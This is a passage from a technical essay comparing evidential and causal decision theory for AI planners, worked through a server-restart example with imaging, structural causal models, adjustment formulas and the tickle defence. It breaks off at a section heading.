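Gibbard and Harper then add an independence condition, which requires that doing A be no evidence for or against the counterfactual, so that P(A > C given A) = P(A > C). Together, the two equations give P(A > C) = P(C given A), and if this holds for every outcome, U(A) equals V(A). The result is consistent with Lewis's proof because it covers only acts and outcomes that meet the condition. If a planner learned C, the condition would usually no longer hold.

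It fails in the server log. The conditional "If this server were restarted, it would have an outage" is true of 29.2% of the servers that the operators restarted, but of only 12% of the whole fleet. If the operators had chosen which servers to restart by tossing a coin, the two figures would match, apart from sampling error.

Andy Egan argued that a chooser should weight outcomes by P(A > C given A), the probability it would give the counterfactual on learning that it had done A. In his example, Mary wants to shoot a dictator, but only if she would hit him. A certain brain lesion causes both murderous tendencies and bad aim. Mary is fairly confident that she doesn't have the lesion and would therefore hit him. But if she learned that she was going to shoot, she would suspect the lesion and expect to miss, so Egan thinks she shouldn't shoot. Fusco points out that Egan's weights are just P(C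 given A), by the equation that Gibbard and Harper give before the independence condition. A planner that used these weights on the server log would get 29.2% again, even though all its calculations were about counterfactuals.

Shaffer objects that Gibbard and Harper's second axiom depends on conditional excluded middle, the principle that either A > C or A > not-C is always true. Quine's well-known counterexample concerns the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. It seems wrong to say that they would have been Italian if they had been compatriots, and equally wrong to say that they would not have been. Shaffer concludes that there is no good reason to think P(A > C) equals P(C given A) in any decision.

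This goes too far because, as Fusco notes, the proof doesn't need conditional excluded middle. It needs only the weaker assumption that each possible world is more similar to itself than any other world is. The Bizet and Verdi example doesn't count against that assumption, though some philosophers reject it too.

Conditional excluded middle matters for U because without it the weights may not add up to 1. Suppose a planner can flip a fair coin and will receive 10 for heads and 2 for tails. If the nearest heads-world and the nearest tails-world are equally similar to the actual world, then "if I flipped it, it would land heads" is false, and so is the same sentence about tails. Both get probability 0, so flipping the coin has a U of 0 when it ought to be 6. Lewis's remedy was to make the main clause about chances. "If I flipped it, heads would have a 50% chance" is true even though the two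 worlds are equally similar to the actual one, and the planner can use the chances as its weights.

### Moving probability instead of discarding it

Lewis's 1976 paper also described imaging, a way to compute these weights from possible worlds:

1. List the possible worlds and give each a probability.
2. For each world, find the most similar world where A holds. If A already holds there, this is the world itself.
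3. Move the whole probability of each world to the world found for it.
4. Add up the probability that now sits on worlds where C holds.

Conditioning on A discards the worlds where A is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Imaging moves the probability of each world where A is false to the most similar worlds where A is true, so that world still affects the probability of what would have happened if A had been true.

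For the server, we can treat the 1,000 cases in the log as equally probable worlds and let A be a restart. The 260 restart cases keep their probability, and we divide the probability of each of the other 740 evenly among the restart cases with the same fault status. We divide it because there is no single best destination, since some restarted faulty servers had outages and others didn't.

| | Already restarted | Outages | Moved to a restart | Outages after moving |
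|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 180 | 72 | 20 | 8 |
| Sound | 80 | 4 | 720 | 36 |
| All | 260 | 76 | 740 | 44 |

The total is 120 outages in 1,000 cases, so the interventional figure is 12%. Moving the restart cases the other way gives 200 outages, so the other interventional figure is 20%.

Dividing a world's weight goes beyond Lewis's original recipe, but it fits the definition in *Letters from Long Ago* (Rabinowicz 2009). There, an imaging function takes a world and a supposition A and returns a probability distribution over worlds where A holds. Different functions produce different versions of causal decision theory. In Lewis's version, the chooser sorts worlds by how the things it cares about depend on its actions (faulty and sound, in the server example). The chooser then divides each world's weight within that world's group according to the chooser's own probabilities. Howard Sobel's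 version divides the weight according to objective chances. The two versions can differ for a gambler who knows that a coin is fair but has a hunch that it will land heads, because only Lewis's version uses the hunch.

This also makes the Bizet and Verdi example less of a problem. Conditional excluded middle holds if all of each world's weight moves to one other world. If a world's weight is split among several worlds, the principle can fail, but the weights still add up to 1. A planner could put half the weight on both composers being French and half on both being Italian, and still complete its calculation.

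The weak point of imaging is the word "similar". Suppose we change what a case has to keep when it moves:

| What each case keeps | Outage if restarted | Outage if left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Its fault status | 12% | 20% |
| Its fault status and its outcome | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| Nothing | 29.2% | 7.0% |

With the second rule, a case with an outage can only move to another case with an outage, so restarts appear to do nothing. With the third rule, each moved case divides its weight evenly among all the cases where the planner's supposition holds, and imaging gives the same answer as conditioning. All three rules satisfy Rabinowicz's definition. Choosing the first rule requires already knowing that a restart can affect an outage but not whether the server was faulty beforehand.

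### Shaffer's regress and his alternative

Shaffer has some grounds for complaining that nobody has defined a minimal change of belief clearly enough. But his main objection to imaging is that it leads to an infinite regress. The imaged probability of C is the probability the planner would give C if it were certain of A. The planner is not certain of A, so Shaffer thinks it must first accept another counterfactual, "if I were certain of A, my beliefs would be such and such". That counterfactual needs a probability too, so the planner must use imaging again, and so on.

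The server calculation shows why no regress arises. Its inputs were 1,000 cases and a rule for moving them, and the rest was arithmetic. Nobody had to predict what they would believe if they were certain of a restart. The answer can be described as what a person would believe in that situation, but the calculation doesn't use that description. Similarly, conditional probability can be described as what one would believe on learning A, but people calculate it by dividing one number by another.

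Shaffer also finds it hard to make sense of a formula that multiplies a present probability by an imaged one, which he compares to multiplying John's probability by James's. But the product has a clear meaning in the server case, where 20% times 40% is the share of all servers that are faulty and would have an outage after a restart.

Shaffer would rather have planners use simple heuristics that need no probabilities for conditionals. His main example is Take the Best, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's rule for choosing between two options. If the chooser recognises only one option, they pick it. If they recognise neither, they guess. If they recognise both, they compare the two on the most reliable cue they have, and go on to the next cue only if the first doesn't separate them. To judge which of two German cities is larger, for example, they might ask which has a team in the Bundesliga,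 the top football league. A variant called Minimalist tries the cues in random order, so the chooser need not know which are reliable. Shaffer also likes Terry Connolly's "action-first" approach, in which the chooser acts after little or no deliberation and learns from what happens.

Take the Best works for comparing city sizes because your guess has no effect on a city's size, so a cue only needs to be correlated with the answer. An action can affect the outcome, so correlation is not enough. Suppose a planner must either restart a server or leave it alone, and its best cue is which option was followed by fewer outages in the log. If that was leaving the server alone, a planner using Take the Best will do the same. Although it calculates nothing, it makes the same mistake as a planner that relied on the 29.2%.

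Acting first is more promising. A planner that restarts some servers and not others, for reasons unrelated to their condition, will learn what restarts do. These trials will lead to some avoidable outages, and the method fails if the alarm determines which servers the planner restarts.

### What a causal model adds

A structural causal model assigns probabilities to counterfactuals by construction. It has a causal graph, an equation for each variable, and a probability distribution over unmodelled factors. If the graph has no loops, the equations and the unmodelled factors together determine the value of every variable. To evaluate "if I were to do A, C would happen", we replace the equation for A with a fixed value and find the settings of the unmodelled factors under which C happens. The probability of the counterfactual is the total probability of those settings. Pearl's book *Causality*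 set out this approach in 2000, nine years before Shaffer wrote that there was no coherent way to assign probabilities to counterfactuals.

Conditional excluded middle holds in these models because, for any setting of the unmodelled factors, C either follows or doesn't. With the coin, one unmodelled factor is how it would land if flipped, so exactly one of the two counterfactuals is true, and each has a probability of 50%. The Bizet and Verdi example isn't a counterexample here because the formal language can't state it. Huber explains in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* that an if-clause may set several variables at once but may not contain "or", and "if they had been compatriots" means "if both had been French or both Italian".

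The language also doesn't allow conditionals inside other conditionals. Shaffer dismissed an earlier proposal by Vann McGee partly for this kind of limitation, because AI systems' plans contain many nested conditionals, and he could fairly make the same objection here. A planner can treat a fixed sequence of actions as one joint setting of several variables, but it would need a richer model to evaluate "if I were to restart it or move its customers elsewhere".

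Huber proves that, in models without loops, intervening is a form of imaging. Each setting of the unmodelled factors determines one world under the original equations and another under the equations with A fixed. An intervention moves the probability of the first world to the second. The "most similar" world should therefore be the one with the same unmodelled factors and the same equations, except for the one that used to determine A. A planner with such a model doesn't need to choose between the three rules for moving server cases, because the model determines which one applies.

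Huber also proves that intervening is a form of conditioning. The proof starts from a broader probability distribution, which gives some probability to every combination of values, including those that break the equations. Conditioning this distribution on the original equations gives the ordinary distribution, and conditioning it on the equations with A fixed gives the interventional one. So P(C given do(A)) is a conditional probability, but the condition is that something has made A true from outside, which is stronger information than A alone. Lewis's collapse does not follow, because his proof requires the probability of "if A, C" to equal P(C given A) within each distribution, including those reached by learning C or not-C. In Huber's result, the counterfactual's probability under the ordinary distribution equals a conditional probability under the broader one.

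The second identity requires the unmodelled factors to have the same probabilities under the original equations and the altered ones. Huber treats this as automatic, but not every broad distribution has this property. In the server example, 20% of servers must be faulty whether the alarm or something else decides on restarts. If faulty servers were more likely to be intervened on, conditioning on an intervention would bring the correlation back.

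A companion paper, Huber's *Intervening is Conditioning*, makes the bolder claim that causal inference is possible without a causal model, as long as we know which variables are the outside factors that determine the others. For each setting of the outside factors, we take the probability of C given A and that setting, and then average over the settings. This formula is the same for every causal graph.

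But the outside factors also determine whether A happens. If a particular setting of them leads to no restart, a restart together with that setting has probability zero, and the probability of an outage given both is undefined. Huber recognises that such gaps can arise and notes that consulting the causal model can fill them, but the method then no longer avoids relying on one. The gaps occur in exactly the cases where the planner's action would not otherwise have happened. For a restart, that is 740 of the 1,000 cases in the server log. The 12% figure comes from filling these gaps on the assumption that a restart works as well on a server with a silent fault as on one that set off the alarm.

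A planner therefore still needs a source for its causal model. It need not be certain of one model, since it can spread its confidence over several, a proposal Huber attributes to Reuben Stern. How it divides that confidence can change which action it should take. Suppose a planner has only the server log and two candidate causal graphs. In the first, a hidden fault leads to both restarts and outages, with the numbers already given. In the second, nothing is hidden and restarts themselves cause outages, so the interventional probabilities of an outage are the same as those in the log, 29.2% with a restart and 7.0% without. If the planner is 70% confident in the first graph, its probability of an outage is 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 29.2%, or about 17%, if it restarts the server, and about 16% if it leaves the server alone. If an outage counts as a loss of 100 and a restart as a loss of 5, the planner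 should restart the server only if it is more than 90% confident in the first graph.

More data of the same kind will not raise that confidence, because both graphs predict the same log. Shaffer observed that planners based on decision theory did well in simple simulated worlds because programmers had given them the causal facts in advance. A planner without those facts needs a different kind of evidence, such as the inspections that found the faults, or a trial in which servers are chosen for restart by coin toss.

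## How does a causal model evaluate a possible action?

Suppose the planner does have that evidence: inspectors have told it which servers were faulty, and engineers have explained the alarm. It can then write a structural causal model with one equation per variable:

- Fault: 20% of servers are faulty.
- Alarm: it sounds for 90% of faulty servers and 10% of sound ones.
- Restart: operators restart a server if its alarm sounds and otherwise leave it alone.
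- Outage: a faulty server has a 40% chance of an outage with a restart and 80% without one. A sound server has a 5% chance either way.

The percentages come from the unmodelled factors. For example, we can represent these factors by giving each server a random number between 0 and 1, and let a faulty server fail if its number is below 0.4 after a restart or below 0.8 without one. Once the number is fixed, the equation is deterministic.

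*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) applies such models to systems that learn which actions bring the most reward. Its method evaluates an action by replacing the action's equation, then computing the other variables in causal order from their original equations. In the server example, "restart if the alarm sounds" becomes "restart". The alarm still sounds for the same servers, but nothing now depends on it, and 20% of servers are still faulty. To get the evidential reading from the same model, the planner would keep all the original equations and consider only the settings in which they produce a restart.

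The two procedures can give very different answers. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a physician gives one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients and another to everyone else. Suppose ages are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and patients recover on the first treatment if their age is below 0.4 and on the second if it is below 0.3. In the records, 37.5% of patients on the second treatment recover but none on the first do, because everyone who got the first was above 0.8. If we replace the physician's equation with one that gives every patient the same treatment, 40% would recover on the first and 30% on the second.

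### The truncated factorisation and adjustment

A planner can do the same calculation with probabilities. In the server model, the probability of any combination of values is a product with one term per variable, each conditional on that variable's direct causes:

P(fault, alarm, restart, outage) = P(fault) × P(alarm given fault) × P(restart given alarm) × P(outage given fault, restart)

An intervention on the restart deletes the restart's own term and leaves the others alone:

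P(fault, alarm, outage given do(restart)) = P(fault) × P(alarm given fault) × P(outage given fault, restart)

This is the truncated factorisation, which Pearl writes as the original product divided by the deleted term. Operators never restart a server with no alarm, so for such a server the deleted term is zero and the division is undefined. The planner can still multiply the remaining terms if it knows them.

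Summing over the alarm and the fault gives the adjustment formula. In general, for a suitable set of variables Z,

P(C given do(A)) = the sum, over all values z of Z, of P(C given A, z) × P(z)

With the fault as Z, each server figure takes one line:

P(outage given do(restart)) = 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 12%

P(outage given do(no restart)) = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 20%

Ordinary conditioning would use P(z given A) in place of P(z), which turns the 12% back into 29.2%.

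Z is suitable if it contains no effects of the action and blocks every back-door path. A back-door path is any path in the graph that connects the action to the outcome and starts with an arrow into the action. Here the only back-door path runs from the restart back to the alarm, back to the fault, and forward to the outage. Including either the alarm or the fault in Z would block it.

Reweighting the log gives the same estimate. Each restart counts as one divided by the probability that operators would have restarted a server in that condition. The 72 outages among restarted faulty servers become 72 ÷ 0.9 = 80, and the 4 among restarted sound servers become 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40, which makes 120 in 1,000. The estimate is fragile because each of those 4 outages counts ten times, so one more would have raised it from 12% to 13%.

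### From a fixed action to a policy

So far the planner has treated all servers alike. If it can hear the alarm, it can instead follow a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Bareinboim and colleagues evaluate a policy the same way as a fixed action, except that the action's new equation is a rule with inputs rather than a constant.

The planner first needs the probability of an outage for each alarm status and action. Of the 260 servers with an alarm, 180 are faulty, and of the 740 without one, 20 are. The model gives:

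| | Outage if restarted | Outage if left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm (260) | 29.2% | 56.9% |
| No alarm (740) | 5.9% | 7.0% |

When the planner detects a server's alarm, the correct interventional probability of an outage after a restart is 29.2%, the same figure that misled the planner with only the log. With the earlier utilities of −100 for an outage and −5 for a restart, restarting a server with an alarm scores −34.2 and leaving it alone scores −56.9. Without an alarm, restarting scores −10.9 and leaving it alone scores −7.0. The planner should therefore restart a server only when its alarm sounds.

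| Policy | Outages per 1,000 | Restarts per 1,000 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never restart | 200 | 0 | −20 |
| Always restart | 120 | 1,000 | −17 |
| Restart only if the alarm sounds | 128 | 260 | −14.1 |
| Restart only if it doesn't | 192 | 740 | −22.9 |

Restarting everything would prevent 8 more outages than following the alarm, but at the price of 740 more restarts.

The best policy is the one the operators were already using, so its outage rate of 12.8% can be read directly from the log. Its advantage over the other policies can't be, because the operators restarted every server with an alarm and no others. The 56.9% and the 5.9% depend on the model's assumption that outages don't depend on the alarm, given whether the server was faulty and whether it was restarted. In effect, the planner uses the 20 faulty servers that set off no alarm and were left alone, 16 of which failed, to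 infer what would have happened without a restart to the 180 that set off the alarm.

Restarting servers as often as the operators did would not reproduce their results. If the planner restarted a random 26% of servers, it would use as many restarts as the operators and have outages in 0.26 × 12% + 0.74 × 20%, or 17.9%, of cases. Bareinboim and colleagues warn generally about this kind of imitation when the imitator cannot see what the original decision-maker saw.

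### When the two readings agree

Most learned forward models contain no explicit equations of this kind. They learn an ordinary conditional probability from records. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, proves that, under certain conditions, this probability equals the interventional probability.

Write h for the recorded history, a for the action, c for the outcome, and u for whatever is hidden. Then

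P(c given h, do(a)) = the sum, over all u, of P(c given h, u, a) × P(u given h)

P(c given h, a) = the sum, over all u, of P(c given h, u, a) × P(u given h, a)

The lines differ only in their last terms. They give the same result if the action carries no information about the hidden state beyond what the history already contains, as happens when the action and the outcome have no hidden common cause. In the server log, the history is empty and the hidden state is the fault. Observing a restart raises the probability of a fault from 20% to 69%, so the two lines give different results. If the log also recorded the alarm, the probability of a fault would be 69% as soon as the alarm sounded, and observing the restart would not change it.

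Hidden state causes a problem here only if it influenced the actions in the training data. Suppose a robot cannot see how heavy a block is. If whoever controlled it during training could not tell either, the choice of push is no evidence of the weight. But if a human operator felt the weight through the controls, pushed heavy blocks harder, and left no record of what they felt, the choice of push is evidence of the weight. Yang and colleagues list several remedies, including random exploration and logging the operator's extra information.

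The past actions must also have varied. If nobody ever took action a after history h, P(c given h, a) is undefined. Adding the alarm to the server log removes the hidden common cause, but the alarm determined which servers were restarted, so the planner can't compare restarted and unrestarted servers with the same alarm status. Adjusting for the fault works better because the alarm made mistakes in both directions, so operators restarted some servers with the fault and some without it, and left others of each kind alone. A log can easily have either a hidden common cause or too little variation, because the more fully it records the reasons for past actions, the fewer comparable cases it may contain in which someone acted differently.

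Finally, the first term in each sum must be the same, so an action must change only its target and have the same effects whoever takes it. Suppose the operators always cleared a server's disk before restarting it, but the planner's restart command doesn't clear it. In the log, the benefits of a clean disk would then look like benefits of restarting.

For a plan with several steps, the conditions must hold at each step given everything recorded up to then. Bareinboim and colleagues simulate a two-stage treatment for alcohol dependence. A physician chooses between behavioural therapy and medication, sees how the patient responds, and decides whether to intensify the treatment. With no hidden common cause, reweighting the records gives an expected outcome of 0.676 for therapy followed by therapy and medication together, which matches the figure computed from the true equations. But a planner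 can't rule out a hidden common cause from the records. Bareinboim and colleagues think experts can judge a causal graph more easily than the bare assumption that no such cause exists.

If the conditions hold and the records cover every action of interest, a causal model adds nothing to the prediction. Madapathi expects the model to help with new combinations of actions, because a planner can replace two equations at once even if nobody has taken both actions together. As Pearl points out, the probabilities under action A and under action B do not alone determine the probabilities under both. If a planner can switch each of ten components on, switch it off or leave it alone, it has 59,049 possible combinations, but the model still has only one equation per variable.

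### What a log leaves open

An interventional probability is identifiable if every causal model that fits both the log and the planner's assumptions gives it the same value. The server log records only restarts and outages, so without assumptions about their causes, it is consistent with a wide range of outage rates for each action. The log has 76 outages after restarts. The 740 servers that operators left alone might all have failed after a restart, or none of them might have, so the outage rate if every server were restarted could be anywhere from 7.6% to 81.6%. The rate with no restarts could be anywhere from 5.2% to 31.2%. Because these ranges overlap, the planner cannot determine from the log alone which action is better.

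Recording more of the state does not help if the important part stays hidden. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a shop whose manager decides each day whether to order stock. An unrecorded operating error, present on 90% of days, affects both the order and the profit. In the records, 10% of days are profitable whatever the stock level and order, so ordering appears to make no difference. The same figures would appear in a shop where profit was pure luck. But if the error did not affect a planner's orders, the planner could make 82% of days profitable with one ordering rule and only 18% with the opposite rule.

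Many planners rely on the Markov property, which means that the future depends on the past only through the present state. The shop's records have this property, and so would the data from a planner's own trials, so a planner cannot tell the two apart by checking for it. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any model with this graph, another model matches it on the observed transitions and rewards but differs on the effects of actions. They also prove the converse, so a planner that knows exactly what its interventions would do may still be unable to tell what the manager's orders are a sign of.

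A hidden common cause does not always make the effect of an action unidentifiable. Suppose that a restart helps only by clearing stuck processes, and the log records whether they were cleared. Restarts clear them 90% of the time, and they clear by themselves on 10% of the servers left alone. The fault affects outages but has no direct influence on the clearing. These outage rates would fit the original log:

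| | Cleared | Not cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted (26%) | 25.8% | 60.4% |
| Left alone (74%) | 5.8% | 7.2% |
| Weighted average | 11% | 21% |

The weighted averages are the effects of clearing, because the restart is the only link between the clearing and the fault, and each column adjusts for it. The planner then combines them with the chance that each action clears the processes:

P(outage given do(restart)) = 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 21% = 12%

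P(outage given do(no restart)) = 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 21% = 20%

The planner has recovered both figures without any record of the fault or the alarm. This method, called front-door adjustment, depends on the graph being right. If restarts also helped in some other way, the answer would be wrong.

Pearl's 1994 paper gives three rules for finding formulas that express an interventional probability in terms of quantities from the log. The first removes an irrelevant observation. The second replaces do(A) with A where the graph shows that seeing A and doing A have the same implications for the outcome. The third removes do(A) where A has no effect on the outcome. Pearl suggested that the rules might be complete, and later work proved that they are, so if they cannot produce such a formula for a given graph, none exists.

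Restarting every server would reduce outages from 200 to 120 per 1,000, but even a perfect experiment couldn't establish whether restarts prevent 80 outages and cause none, or prevent 160 and cause 80 others. Yang and colleagues show that data on what actually happened determine the average effect of switching actions but not how often the switch would do harm, since nobody sees the same server both restarted and left alone. A planner that only maximises expected utility can ignore this distinction, but one with a rule against causing outages would need further assumptions.

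### Actions in planning languages

Planning researchers treated actions as interventions well before they had causal graphs. In STRIPS, a planning language from the early 1970s, each action's description lists the facts that the action requires, makes true and makes false. Every other fact stays the same. The planner therefore infers nothing about what led to an action from the fact that it was taken.

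The situation calculus expresses the same idea in logic. Poole (2013), in *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I*, first published in 1996, combines it with probability and utility. There, do(A, S) stands for the situation that results from attempting action A in situation S. Two rules determine whether a robot is carrying a key:

- After trying to pick up the key, the robot is carrying it if the two were in the same place and the attempt succeeded.
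- After any action other than picking up or putting down the key, the robot is carrying it if it was carrying it before and did not drop it by accident.

The second rule is a frame axiom, which states what an action leaves unchanged. Writing one for every action and every unaffected fact would take far too long, which is known as the frame problem. Poole follows Raymond Reiter's solution, which specifies all the conditions under which each changeable fact holds after an action. Poole then assigns probabilities to chance events, such as dropping the key.

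Those probabilities do not depend on which action the robot chooses. Suppose earlier robots mostly tried to pick up a key where they could see one, so their attempts were evidence that a key was there. In Poole's model, the robot's own attempt to pick up the key in room 111 does not change the probability that the key was in the room.

Poole scores a plan by working out where it leads under each possible combination of chance events, then averaging the resulting utilities, weighted by each combination's probability. In one example, a robot gains 1,000 for reaching a laboratory and loses 1,000 for falling down some stairs. The direct route to the door passes the stairs and uses 50 units of resources, while the safe route uses 70, and the resources used are subtracted from the utility. If the robot is otherwise sure to get in, it should take the safe route once the chance of a fall exceeds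 about 1%. Plans can also branch, but only on what sensors report. A plan for a server can include "if the alarm sounds, restart", but it can include "if the server is faulty, restart" only if a sensor detects faults.

The simplest planning languages leave too much unchanged. They follow what Pearl calls the "delta" rule, under which an action makes its target fact true if it was false and alters nothing else. Applied to the server log, this rule would make restarts seem useless, as did the imaging rule that kept every case's outcome fixed.

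A designer can add the indirect effects to each action's list, but the lists grow quickly. If a robot carries ten objects and might drop any of them during a move, the move has 1,024 possible results. Poole's approach needs only one persistence rule per object, and he shows that descriptions in a probabilistic version of STRIPS can be exponentially larger. In Pearl's solution, an action overrides one mechanism and the remaining mechanisms determine what follows. Facts downstream of the action are recomputed, and all others persist.

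### Revising beliefs and updating them

Suppose that exactly one of two servers is down, and it is equally likely to be either. If a monitor reports that the first is working, the second must be down. If an engineer instead makes sure that the first is working, repairing it if necessary, the second still has a 50% chance of being down. In both cases the planner is certain that the first server works, but it should believe different things about the second.

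Logicians call the first kind of belief change "revision" and the second "update". Revision adds new information about a world that has not changed, so the planner can keep its belief that exactly one server is down. Update adjusts beliefs to match a change in the world, and the repair may have made that belief false. Conditioning is a form of revision, while intervening, like imaging, is a form of update. Ramsey's test for indicative conditionals is also naturally understood as revision, so a planner that applied it to "if I repair the first server" would treat its own repair as a report that the server had been working all along.

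A planner needs both revision and updating. When an alarm sounds, the planner revises the probability of a fault from 20% to 69%. When it considers a restart, it updates the probability of an outage from 56.9% to 29.2% and leaves the probability of a fault at 69%. If the server still has an outage after the restart, the planner should revise the probability of a fault again, to 95%, because 72 of the 76 outages after a restart were on faulty servers.

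The order of these steps matters. Pearl notes that the truncated factorisation starts from general knowledge of a domain, before any observation of the particular case. A planner that has already examined a server must also know which of its findings will still be true after the action. For example, a restart will clear a full memory but won't repair a worn-out disk.

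## Is conditional probability enough if the planner knows what drives its choice?

An evidentialist can agree that considering a restart should not change the probability of a fault, but deny that this requires a special rule for actions. The 29.2% outage rate describes servers restarted by operators who had heard an alarm. Suppose a planner that cannot hear the alarm takes over. Its choice depends on its program, its utilities and its general figures about servers. None of these varies with the condition of the server in front of it, so its decision to restart a server is no evidence of a fault. The probability of a fault is 20% given either choice, and ordinary conditioning gives the same figures as the interventional reading, a 12% chance of an outage with a restart and 20% without. An evidential planner would therefore restart the server too. Knowing what its choice depends on is enough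 for the planner to reject the 29.2% figure, but it cannot calculate the right one from the log alone. It still needs the inspectors' outage rates for faulty and sound servers.

The forum post *Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?* suggests that some well-known objections to evidential decision theory make the same mistake as a planner that relies on the 29.2%. The frequencies in the story may come from people who choose differently from the person now deciding. The post considers people who supposedly should avoid the doctor because patients at a surgery are more likely to be ill. If they would not accept worse odds on being healthy once they were in the waiting room, their own conditional probabilities never gave them a reason to stay at home. Similarly, a planner that would still bet on a fault at 20% just after sending a restart command should not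 have used 69% when deciding whether to send it.

### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this reply into a general argument in the early 1980s. Its name comes from an imaginary chooser who feels a tickle in one finger exactly when some hidden condition holds. Once the chooser has noticed the tickle, they learn nothing more about the condition from their action, which means the tickle "screens off" the condition from the action.

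Real choosers rarely get such a signal, but Eells thought that a rational chooser always has a substitute, the "metatickle", a proposition describing the chooser's own beliefs and desires. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) sets out the argument in a few equations. Let C be a hidden common cause, A the action, S the state the chooser cares about and T the metatickle.

1. C can influence a rational choice only through the chooser's beliefs and desires. Given T, it therefore makes no further difference to the choice: P(A given T and C) = P(A given T and not-C).
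2. Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so given T, the action is no evidence about C: P(C given T and A) = P(C given T and not-A).
3. The action was evidence about S only because it was evidence about C, so P(S given A and T) = P(S given T).

A chooser who knows T will therefore give S the same probability whichever action it considers, as causal decision theory requires.

For example, suppose Cheryl's potassium deficiency affects whether she eats a banana only through a craving. She feels the craving on 90% of days with the deficiency and 10% of other days, and she nearly always gives in to it. On a day with a craving, her chance of a migraine is about 65% whether or not she eats the banana, and eating scores −12.1 while abstaining scores −13.1. On a day without a craving, the chance is about 12%, and eating scores −1.4 while abstaining scores −2.4. Eating scores higher by 1, the value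 of the banana, on both kinds of day, so she should eat it.

The first step is the weakest, because a cause could also affect a choice by changing how the chooser turns beliefs and desires into a decision. Eells had to assume that any such effect was negligible. Richard Jeffrey offered a version without common causes, in which people act on the beliefs they have at the end of deliberation. Those beliefs already include whatever the act would have revealed.

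Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, objects that neither of them explained how a chooser comes to know these beliefs. He builds on a model by Brian Skyrms in which deliberation is a feedback loop. A leaning towards an action is evidence about the state, and this evidence changes the expected utilities, which then change the leaning. Huttegger changes one of Skyrms's assumptions and finds that evidential and causal decision theory agree more often than philosophers had thought. They still conflict in some cases where choosers expect not to be fully effective as agents.

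Huw Price also reconciles the theories, but in a different way. In *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) consider an account on which A counts as a cause of B because it is rational to do A to get B. They discuss Michael Dummett's example of a man who finds, over several months, that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it. Dummett thought that if the man could find no ordinary explanation, it would be rational to keep saying it. On this account, saying "Click!" may then count as a cause of the bill's absence. But the account can't use causes to decide whether an action is rational, because it uses rationality to decide what counts as a cause. A planner with the server log would still need Eells's kind of argument to reject the 29.2%.

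### Conditioning on the inputs to a decision

AI alignment researchers have made a similar argument on their forums. In *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist*, Christiano claims that the evidential and causal rules agree if the planner's probabilities have all the independences that its causal graph implies and the planner conditions on "I choose X after receiving inputs Z", where Z is everything that went into the choice. A full graph would have to include the planner and all its computation, which is far more than it can model. But once the planner conditions on Z, it can ignore everything further upstream.

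A second forum post, *Is EDT correct?*, applies the idea to a law of physics that affects both the number of planets and whether an agent chews gum. The law would have to influence the agent through the agent's values or impulses, so the correlation between chewing gum and the number of planets should vanish once the agent accounts for what it knows about its own thinking.

Critics in the comments on Christiano's post asked whether the evidentialist was implicitly using causal knowledge, since identifying the inputs to a decision means knowing what causes it. One reply was that any planner must have access to its inputs to decide, and that this requires much less than a causal model of the world. This seems right for a program with a defined list of inputs, but less convincing if heat, hardware faults or a quirk of training also affects the output.

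Another comment concerned prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen if a government adopts a policy. Voters may use the prices to decide whether to support the policy, but the prices are conditional on the politicians' choice, not the voters'. If politicians adopt the policy only when they privately expect good times, the prices will make it look good even if it does nothing. A planner that uses the operators' log likewise conditions on someone else's decision.

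### When the choice is still evidence

The strongest objection in those comments was that a planner can't condition on inputs it can't observe. Suppose a planner runs on the server it is judging, and a fault distorts its calculations so that it restarts 90% of faulty servers and 10% of sound ones. If the planner can't detect the distortion, its own restart is as strong a sign of a fault as the operators' restarts were. The evidential figures are again 29.2% and 7.0%, but now they correctly describe the planner's own record. Forcing a restart would still lead to an outage in only 12% of cases. If the distortion also slowed the calculations, and the planner could time them, the delay would be a tickle.

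An agent's action can also differ from its choice. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* raises this problem for a prisoner's dilemma in which the two prisoners' choices are highly correlated. If a prisoner knows what drives her choice, the choice itself can give her no further evidence about what the other prisoner will do, but a slip in carrying it out may still do so. Likewise, if faulty servers sometimes restart by themselves, a restart is evidence of a fault even when the planner's command to restart is not. The planner can avoid this problem by conditioning on the command instead of the restart.

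Sometimes deliberation doesn't settle on an answer. Khan discusses Tereza, who is in Damascus when Death tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already written down the city where he predicts she will be. Surviving is worth 10, and fleeing to Aleppo subtracts 1. If his prediction is 99% reliable, staying has an evidential score of 0.1 and fleeing −0.9, so an evidential chooser stays. A causal chooser who leans towards staying will expect Death in Damascus and prefer to flee, but if she leans towards fleeing, she will expect him in Aleppo and prefer to stay. For her, the two options tie when she gives fleeing a probability of about 45%. (Khan gives 47.4%, which does not match the payoffs.) Khan shows that Huttegger's method makes the two theories agree here only under questionable assumptions about how deliberation screens off the act.

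In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) give a case that they say Eells's defence doesn't cover. An AI agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal is real, and can predict perfectly from the agent's code whether it would pay if asked. The researcher asks for $100 million in just two circumstances: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The researcher explains all this in the request.

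Given the request, paying means no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing means a scandal and a loss of $150 million. An evidential agent therefore pays, although paying does not affect whether there is a scandal. Before any request arrives, an agent that would pay has an expected loss of 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150, or $100.2 million. An agent that would refuse has an expected loss of $0.6 million, all from the scandal.

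Self-knowledge would help if the agent knew what the researcher had predicted, because it could then infer from the prediction and the request whether there is a scandal. But the prediction matches the agent's own answer, so the agent can't know one without knowing the other. If it is certain that it will pay, it can infer that there is no scandal and that paying is a waste. It then has to evaluate refusing, which it is certain it won't do.

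### Actions with probability zero

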